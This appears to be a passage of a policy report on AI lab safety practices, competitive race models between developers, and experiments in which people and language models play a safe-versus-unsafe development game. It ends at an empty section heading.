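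The share of computing power used for safety would be the most useful figure for a lab whose main expense is chips, but neither the index nor the survey covers it. OpenAI's pledge is three years old, and Gan's model describes a hypothetical lab. Other areas of responsible AI have similar gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy or explainability.

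Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled a list of companies' technical safety research publications up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The extended list includes 46 publications from Anthropic since the start of 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba Cloud and none from the other four companies.

The yearly figures show no general decline. Anthropic published 7 pieces in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Over the same years, OpenAI published 2, 12 and 9, and Google DeepMind published 13, 11 and 9. Even if fiercer competition was putting pressure on safety research in this period, Anthropic nearly tripled its output. But the count gives a modest paper the same weight as a huge project, and it leaves out unpublished work. Z.ai, for example, reports having at least ten safety staff but has no publications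 on the list.

The institute asked companies for the longest period in which any single outside evaluator had continuous access to a model before release. Two companies chose "more than two weeks" from a list that went up to more than five weeks. These answers leave out the companies' own testing, which may be much longer.

The quality of testers' access matters at least as much as the number of days they get. OpenAI gave some testers a version that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests, which makes dangerous abilities easier to find. Google DeepMind switched off the relevant filters on Gemini 3.1 Pro but then made what it called very minor changes before release, so the testers examined a slightly different model from the one released. OpenAI's outside tests finished after many of its own employees had begun using the model, so they could still have delayed the public release but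 came too late to prevent an accident inside the company.

The tests that companies skip may be more revealing. Human uplift trials, which compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without help from an AI, need volunteers, supervision and time. According to the institute, no company ran one on the flagship model the institute assessed, and hardly any obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

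### Share and amount

Even with an accurate figure for computing power, people could disagree about what it shows. Suppose a lab has 100 units and uses 10 for safety research and 90 to make its models more capable. A defence contract or a new investor then pays for another 100 units. The lab halves the safety share from 10 to 5 percent, so safety research still receives 10 units and capability research receives 190.

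| Measure | Before | After | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety computing | 10 units | 10 units | How much safety research can the lab run? |
| Safety share | 10% | 5% | How much of its resources does the lab give up for safety? |
| Capability units per safety unit | 9 | 19 | Is safety research keeping up? |
| Safety's share of the new computing power | – | 0% | What did the lab do with the extra resources? |

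The lab can truthfully say that it has taken no chips away from safety, though critics can point out that safety's share of its chips has halved. Under Gan's square-root assumption, capability research now moves √(190/90), or about 1.45, times as fast as before, while the speed of safety research is unchanged.

The lab may even get less safety work done than before if its models have grown, because larger models take more computing power to run. If each experiment on the new model takes twice as much, the same 10 units will cover half as many experiments.

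A rising safety share can make a lab look more careful even when its safety researchers have less to work with. If a struggling lab loses half of its 100 units of resources and raises the safety share from 10 to 15 percent, its safety researchers have 7.5 units instead of 10.

The most useful measure of how a sponsor or a rival affects a lab is the share of the lab's new computing power that goes to safety, because it isolates what the lab did when its circumstances changed. An outsider who could ask a lab for only four numbers should probably ask for its total computing power and its safety computing power at two dates, which are needed to calculate this share.

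### Military ties and classified models

The institute's new indicator on military use is the closest recent equivalent to the military codes in GCRI's surveys, and it is much more detailed. It lists each company's military contracts, partners, dates and stated limits on use. Occasionally it also shows how much a military tie matters to the company, which the 2020 survey could not do. For example, defence accounts for 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue.

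Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have all acknowledged military work. Their average score in the index is 1.54, compared with 0.74 for the three Chinese companies. The Chinese companies' military ties are mostly American allegations, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny. Because this comparison is mainly between Western companies and Chinese ones, which publish less about safety, it is not evidence that military work makes a company careful. Scores among the six range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral. Every company in the index has a known or alleged military tie, so there is no comparison group without one.

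Military use has no separate grade. The experts explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its model Claude and a deadly strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the link. It still received a B-, the highest grade for current harms. The grade and the criticism are compatible, because a company can test a model thoroughly and then sell it to an army that uses it to choose targets, although Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called Anthropic's position a contradiction.

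The index also mentions Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic launched in June 2025 for American national-security customers. Anthropic says these models "refuse less" when they handle classified material. Refusing less does not necessarily make them less safe, because an intelligence analyst can't use a model that declines to read secret documents. But the index assesses companies' flagship models, so Anthropic could test Claude Gov more or less carefully than the public Claude without changing its risk-assessment grade. Outsiders would need separate test results for Claude Gov to know whether Anthropic removed only the refusals that obstructed legitimate work.

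## The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model of a race

A scorecard can show that a lab tests its models less than it used to, but not whether a rival is the reason. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead calculates how much safety rational teams would give up if rivalry were the only pressure on them. The paper began as an eight-page report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and a journal version followed in 2016. Its model leaves out customers, regulators and armies, which makes it fairly easy to see what adding each of them would change.

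### The rules of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a capability, c, which is how fast it could develop AI without precautions. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe capability as the result of talent, money and other resources. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

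The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because only the winner runs its AI.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster. So e measures the team's loss from a rival's safe victory as a fraction of its loss from a disaster. The name is a little misleading, because two companies on good terms would still have high enmity if the loser went bankrupt.

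Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

### Two teams that know who is ahead

Suppose two teams both know that one leads by D in capability. The leader picks a safety level s. The trailing team can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to it, or cut its own safety to just under s − D and overtake. Overtaking is worth almost s − D to it, because that is the probability of avoiding disaster at its reduced safety level.

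Undercutting is therefore worthwhile only if s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses D/e, or total safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the trailing team could accept defeat, worth 0.3, or cut its own safety level to just under 0.4 and win, worth almost 0.4, so it would undercut the leader. When the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, and the trailing team gains nothing by undercutting.

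The chance of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity is as follows.

| Capability lead (D) | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Both teams do worse in this equilibrium than they would if both chose total safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the equilibrium payoffs are 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the trailing team. Under total safety, the leader would still win and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. But the trailing team could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8, so total safety would not last unless something enforced it.

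In the model, the trailing team never wins, and the leader reduces safety only because the trailing team threatens to cut corners. Real people also seem most tempted to cut corners when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged chose the unsafe option more often.

Armstrong and colleagues don't mention that safety levels below D/e can also be equilibria. This happens if the trailing team picks a level so low that it would regret winning with it, and the leader has to lower its own level to stay ahead. Ruling out such choices leaves D/e as the only equilibrium, so their answer stands.

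### What the teams know

Real teams may not know who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues compare public information, in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities, with private information, in which each team knows only its own. They add a third case in which teams don't know even their own capabilities. They thought this case was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Public information is probably a better fit today because companies can try each other's models on the day of release, though not the models a lab hasn't released.

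To compare the cases, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, because teams tend to be far apart in capability and a team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions.

If two teams know nothing about either's capability, each has an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the cut makes those wins more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(2e). With private information, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take greater risks.

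The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for a few sample values:

| Teams | μ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race in this model is never more dangerous when teams don't know where they stand than when they do. A team that doesn't know its position might already be well ahead, in which case cutting corners would only endanger a win it was going to have anyway. Knowing its position lets a team cut corners when doing so would help it win.

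When capabilities are public, the risk comes from close races. When they are private, a strong team plays it safe, so a risky team wins only if every team happens to be weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ grows. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. The second row of the table is an exception, and they acknowledge later in the paper that public information can be safer than private information when both μ and e are low.

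### More teams and more enmity

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. With public information, the best team's average lead over the runner-up is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so adding teams shrinks the average lead. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

With private information, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it. When μ is 4 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two, because the winner among more teams is less likely to be weak. But Armstrong and colleagues write that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget what they knew about each other.

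More enmity between teams either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through trust between nations, shared technology and joint projects.

Sharing the winnings would also reduce the risk. Bova and colleagues added a "windfall clause" to the model, in which teams promise in advance to give part of the prize to good causes. Suppose two teams promise half of it, and each values a safe AI at 0.5 if the rival takes the prize and at 0.6 if good causes do. By Bova and colleagues' formula, effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and with a lead of 0.2 the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 36 percent. The reduction depends on everyone believing that the winner will keep its promise when the prize is so valuable.

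### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, which isn't true of real research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the outcome partly a matter of luck. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a parameter called decisiveness, m, determines how much a higher score improves a state's odds. A state that is 0.2 ahead after subtracting safety wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5 and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches D/e, its level in the 2013 model, which is therefore the special case without luck.

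Luck generally makes the race safer because giving up safety improves a team's odds by less. It also weakens the surprising result about information. In an example with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, a team gains little by undercutting even a close rival on safety, and public information lets weak teams see that they needn't try. Total ignorance is at least as safe as private information throughout.

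Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. They spent heavily and later went ahead with the first test even though some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

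The story fits the model, but enmity alone could also explain it. The United States entered the war in December 1941, so the harm from losing to Germany grew over the same years as confidence in the bomb.

### One winner and one decision

Of the model's assumptions, a single winner looks least like the present AI industry, where several companies release similar models within months of each other. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people may overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Teams act on their own estimate of enmity, e, so the paper could reduce the risk of disaster by persuading them that e is lower than they thought.

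Disasters could also come from more than one developer. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the loser's precautions towards overall safety as well as the winner's, since a state may run dangerous tests long before anybody wins. In their model, both states spend less on safety because part of the benefit of each state's caution goes to its rival. This externality makes the original model look too optimistic.

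The teams also choose their safety level once and never revise it. A real lab can cut testing and restore it months later when a rival falls behind. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, although in its basic version only the unsafe developer suffers from an accident. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, object to the assumption that decisions are made only once and let firms change speed at any time.

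Modeling a race over time can reverse the conclusion that close races are more dangerous. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in a 2021 model of this kind by Stafford and others, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A later draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), *Safety Not Guaranteed*, suggests that moderate hostility is less dangerous because a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a bigger lead never increases the risk. This disagreement matters for anyone who hopes that a comfortable American lead over China would make everybody safer.

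Governments may also face a cruder choice than a level between 0 and 1. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. They include luck too. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with fairly little luck, their formulas give the following results:

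- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what victory is worth, both states race.
- Above about 8.9 times, both pause.
- In between, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

When one state is ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

The 2013 model already allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing, as it is whenever enmity (e) is below 1, though Roussel and colleagues present this as an advance on that model. Their thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 convert to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. Their version does add the possibility of restraint between equally capable teams. In the original, two such teams take no precautions unless enmity is exactly zero, because the slightest cut in precautions wins the race. That conclusion looks like a product of letting teams vary their precautions continuously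 and leaving out luck, and nobody should apply it literally to two closely matched labs.

### Safety that does more than slow a team down

In the model, each point of safety reduces a team's speed by one point. If it reduced speed by only half a point, the same argument about undercutting would give a safety level of 2D/e, and the chance of disaster in the standard example (a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5) would fall from 60 to 20 percent. Testing methods that slow a team down less can therefore reduce the risk as much as a bigger lead.

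Some safety work may not slow a developer down, and may even help it win. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the example of self-driving cars, which consumers are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. Chatbots and coding tools seem to be a mixed case, because customers notice when a model deletes their files but not when it might help a stranger make a weapon.

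Competition can even slow deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes release too early to gain an advantage, but may also wait to let a rival experiment first and learn from the results. The 2013 model cannot produce this delay because no one in it learns from another's release.

A regulator is easy to add to the model. Suppose the law forbids any safety level below 0.5, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 as before. The trailing team can't go below 0.5, so the leader can raise its own level to 0.7, well above the legal minimum, and still win. The chance of disaster then falls from 60 to 30 percent. This assumes that inspectors can measure a safety level, which no one can do at present.

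A deeper problem is that s stands for both a team's safety effort and the safety that results. In the model, a team that gives up enough speed is certain to be safe, and half the effort produces half the safety. In reality, no lab knows how to guarantee safety, however much speed it gives up, and some precautions probably achieve nothing. The model can show which changes make racers more careful, but its 60 percent figure is not a forecast.

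### The same resources among more developers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each new team brings its own capability, so adding teams increases total resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models more firms sharing a fixed pool of money and chips. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in "doom". As the number of firms rises, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

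There is also a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn the public about their products while spending billions on them, even if the warnings are sincere.

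More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when the number of firms is below that critical number, since each firm can fund more safety work, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in a small industry. It is hard to tell which case applies now, because that depends on how likely and how bad the firms think a catastrophe would be.

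Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slowly, because its competitors should then slow down too. Something similar happens in the two-team example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5. If the trailing team could bind itself to a safety level of 0.8, the leader could choose 1 without falling behind, and the trailing team's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. It would still lose the race, but it would no longer face a 60 percent chance of disaster. Such a promise is hard to make believable, because once the leader has slowed down, the trailing team would gain by breaking it.

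### What a military sponsor might change

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss military sponsorship, so any account of how it would affect the race they model is an interpretation, not a result of the paper. A sponsor could plausibly change enmity, secrecy, the budget and the cost of precautions.

Military sponsorship would most obviously affect enmity, e. A lab that worried about losing some customers to a rival might start to see defeat as a threat to the nation once it works for a defence ministry. If this raised e from 0.5 to 0.8, with a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 75 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks with the bomb if its competitor had been Britain. They also think states have little reason to skimp on safety for a new fighter jet or tank, even against a bitter enemy, because coming second would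 do them little harm. By that reasoning, buying an office assistant for an army shouldn't raise e much, but a crash programme for a decisive weapon would.

The Manhattan Project is also a reason not to attribute all risk-taking to rivalry. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose. In the model, a leader whose only serious rival has dropped out takes every precaution. Secrecy, habit and the momentum of a large programme may have kept the project at its old pace, and the model's enmity parameter, e, doesn't include any of these.

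Secrecy would move the race from public towards private information, which can raise or lower the chance of disaster in the model. With two teams, the chance falls from 42 to 33 percent if μ is 2 and e is 1, but rises from 67 to 78 percent if both are 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which would be a drawback in either case.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s as an example of secrecy doing harm. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. The Americans plainly hurried because they misjudged their rival, but the main evidence here is the number of missiles they built, which does not show whether they neglected safety.

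A bigger budget raises capability, and its effect depends on who gets it. Starting from a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5:

| Who gets the money | Gain in capability | New lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.2 | 60% |
| Leader | 0.1 | 0.3 | 40% |
| Trailing team | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Both teams | 0.1 each | 0.2 | 60% |
| Trailing team | 0.5 | 0.3, with the order reversed | 40% |

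Jensen and colleagues found much the same pattern in a model where developers buy computing power. A small subsidy to one developer can reduce safety, but a large enough subsidy leaves its rivals unable to compete, which lets the developer be careful. They also found that subsidising a developer who is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety. A defence ministry that gave a modest contract to the most responsible lab might therefore make AGI development less safe.

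A sponsor could also reduce how much safety work slows a lab by lending its test ranges and engineers. If that halved the speed lost to each point of safety while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would be 0.5 and the chance of disaster 50 percent, compared with 60 percent without a sponsor. If it cut the lost speed by only a tenth, with the same rise in enmity, the chance of disaster would be about 72 percent. Whether sponsorship raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on how much it increases enmity and how much it reduces the speed lost to safety, and nobody has measured either for a real lab.

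## Experiments in which people and language models play a race

The formal models assume that every team works out its best move, but real people often don't. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how players behave in a simple race. In the first, pairs of strangers competed for small sums of money. In the second, language models played the same game against copies of themselves.

### The rules

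Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed the game for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and had each one act as a company competing with a single rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously choose between Safe development, which moves them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. They then see each other's choices, earnings, risk and position. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. A race therefore takes nine rounds on average, and players cannot time a switch to Unsafe development for the final rounds.

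Each round also pays a few points, with 100 points worth £2:

| Your choice | Your points if the rival chooses Safe | Your points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earns more points in any single round, whatever the rival does. At the end, the player who has gone furthest wins another 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each. The winner, or either player in a tie, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race, but a loser faces no setback, however often they chose Unsafe. The probability of a setback is the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

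Suppose the cap is 60 percent and both players choose Safe for five rounds, so each has 5 steps and 5 points. In the sixth round one player switches to Unsafe, the other stays with Safe, and the race ends, as on a sample screen in the paper. The player who switched wins by half a step and has 107.4 points. One of their six choices was Unsafe, so their risk of losing all their points is 60/6 = 10 percent, and their expected earnings are about 97 points. The other player keeps 5.6 points. If both had stayed with Safe, they would have tied with 56 points each.

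One late Unsafe choice can therefore win the race at little risk, but if both players choose Unsafe throughout, neither gets ahead and both run the maximum risk. Over an average race of nine rounds, the expected earnings per player are:

| Cap on setback risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 |

The players face a collective action problem when the cap is 60 or 90 percent, but not when it is 10 percent, because at 10 percent two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones.

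### What people chose

Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. The main regressions use 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. On average, participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting any data. They expected people to play more safely under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. The share of Unsafe choices was 55.8 percent under the 60 percent cap and 56.4 percent under the 90 percent cap, and people who picked bolder gambles did not play the race any differently.

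People behaved the same way under both caps, which is striking if it holds up. A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about a 33 percent chance of losing everything under the lower cap and a 51 percent chance under the higher one.

Fernández Domingos and Han later added the 10 percent cap, under which 64 percent of choices were Unsafe. One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions. It is also hard to attribute to the cap alone, because the researchers ran the three versions on different dates and with different mixes of participants. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants under the 10 percent cap and 23 percent under the 60 percent cap.

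### Responding to a rival

Neither hypothesis was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so (regression coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002).

A coefficient of this kind describes a change in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of choosing Unsafe divided by the probability of choosing Safe. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient gives the number by which the odds are multiplied, here 1.83. For example, a participant who chose Safe last round and is level with their rival might have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe next if the rival also chose Safe. A second participant in the same position, but whose rival chose Unsafe, would then have a chance of about 65 percent.

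The coefficient for being ahead is -0.296 (p = 0.048), so each step of lead multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by 0.74. Someone with a 50 percent chance when level would have a 43 percent chance when one step ahead and a 57 percent chance when one step behind. This is the measured basis for the claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices, and it is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients for the other cases gives a different picture:

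| Previous round | Effect of a one-step lead on the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | × 0.74 |
| You chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | × 0.92 |
| You chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | × 1.19 |
| Both chose Unsafe | × 1.23 |

Participants who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. A simpler regression that ignores combinations of position and previous choice finds no significant effect of position. Unsafe choices put people ahead, so the leaders probably include many who preferred Unsafe from the start. This could hide a fear of falling behind, but the experiment can't separate that fear from the initial preference.

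The results also depend on the statistical model. Without a variable for each participant's first choice, the p-value for being ahead rises from 0.048 to 0.113. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, the effect of the rival's choice falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), an odds ratio of 1.33. This regression may understate copying, because two strangers who copy each other will end up with similar levels of Unsafe play, which are then counted as part of the pair's baseline.

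Researchers who search their data after their main hypotheses fail can test many variables in many combinations, and about one in 20 variables with no real effect will pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. Even peer-reviewed findings often fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 published claims, of which 151 (55 percent) held up. The response to a rival's choice seems fairly likely to replicate, partly because people copy each other in many similar games. The evidence for an effect of being ahead is much weaker, with p = 0.048 in one of several specifications.

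### Four simple strategies

To explain the copying, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe players never change their move. Conditionally Safe and "Conditionally Antisocial Safe" players copy their rival's last move, but the former open with Safe and the latter with Unsafe. Simulated players tend to adopt the strategy of whoever earns more and occasionally switch strategies at random.

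When imitation is strong, Always Unsafe dominates at the 10 percent cap, the copier that opens with Unsafe dominates at 60 percent, and the copier that opens with Safe (Conditionally Safe) dominates at 90 percent. The last result comes from a quirk of the rules. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a Conditionally Safe player stays half a step behind throughout, loses the race, and so never faces a setback. Losing this way earns 16.6 points over nine rounds, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival from the start.

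This version of the model predicts that players choose Unsafe about 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three caps, but people chose it 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. The simulation fits better when the researchers make its players 200 times less sensitive to differences in earnings and let them switch at random more often. That better fit is only modest support for the strategies, because players who pay little attention to earnings will choose Unsafe close to half the time in almost any game.

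### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game. The models are called "frontier" in the paper's full title, but five of the seven come from their makers' smaller and cheaper lines. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, averaged over the three caps, and what best predicted its later choices.

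| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of Unsafe play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Risk cap |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None clear |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Risk cap |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Risk cap |

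GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human average, but the model barely reacted to its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did. People also varied far more than the copies of any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the race histories into 11 groups of similar play. Human histories appeared in all 11, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's histories fell into three.

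Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest. Its 33 percent average implies that it also mostly chose Safe under the 60 percent cap. This is the most profitable policy for two players who always act alike, as two copies of a model roughly do. It may be good reasoning about the game, but a lab can't count on its competitors thinking exactly as it does.

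A short description of the player's character strongly affected the models' choices. Changing it from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested at all six levels. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (-0.015). If a company let a model decide how much testing to do, whoever wrote the model's instructions could largely determine the decision.

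Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models:

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% Unsafe | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% Unsafe | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily as the number of players increased. This is little evidence for or against the theoretical prediction that crowded races are more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs. Under the paper's formula, when everyone chooses Safe in a round, each player gains 1 point in a two-player race but loses 0.2 points in a five-player race.

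GPT-5-nano, given no character description, chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when in last place, which fits the idea that players choose Unsafe more often when they fall behind. When described as daring, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when in last place (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that frequent Unsafe choices put players in the lead, a complication that also affects the human data.

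The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. It never chose Unsafe in the technology story, but chose it up to a third of the time in other stories with identical rules. The larger models may well have followed the game better, but the study doesn't show whether they did.

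### From the game to real labs

Every participant in the human experiment had a rival, so it can't show that competition makes people act less safely. Someone racing alone against the clock might have chosen Unsafe just as often. Policymakers concerned with AI races should probably conclude from the experiment that safety choices can spread from one competitor to another, and treat even this as provisional.

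The stakes were also tiny, with a prize of £2 and a worst setback that cost a participant little more. A chief executive has a fortune and a reputation to lose, which could make them more careful when leading or more desperate when behind.

Labs are organisations, which may compete harder than individuals. In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, Wildschut and Insko (2025) asked 398 students to choose once between cooperating and competing. Those who believed they were voting as part of a group competed more than those who acted alone. Earlier explanations for this difference include distrust of other groups and the ease of avoiding personal blame. Players with more control over the payoffs also competed more, so weakness isn't the only thing that makes people aggressive. Unlike a lab, however, a group of students has no safety team, lawyers or regulators to slow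 it down.

The game's most serious gap is that an accident hurts only the player who caused it. This leaves out the harm to others that makes AI accidents a public problem. It also means that a player who falls behind is safe from the leader's accidents, whereas a real lab would remain exposed to them.

In a climate change experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, six people each received €40 and had to contribute a total of €120 to prevent a catastrophe. If they fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent. Contributions rose when the risk was high, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*. But *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that only about half of the groups reached the target even at 90 percent. Nobody in the game could win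 a prize by contributing less, so a race with a shared catastrophe might go worse.

Neither race experiment included anything like a military sponsor. No one paid players to finish early or demanded proof of reliability. Each side could also see exactly how far the other had got, whereas a classified project would try to hide its progress.

### A better test

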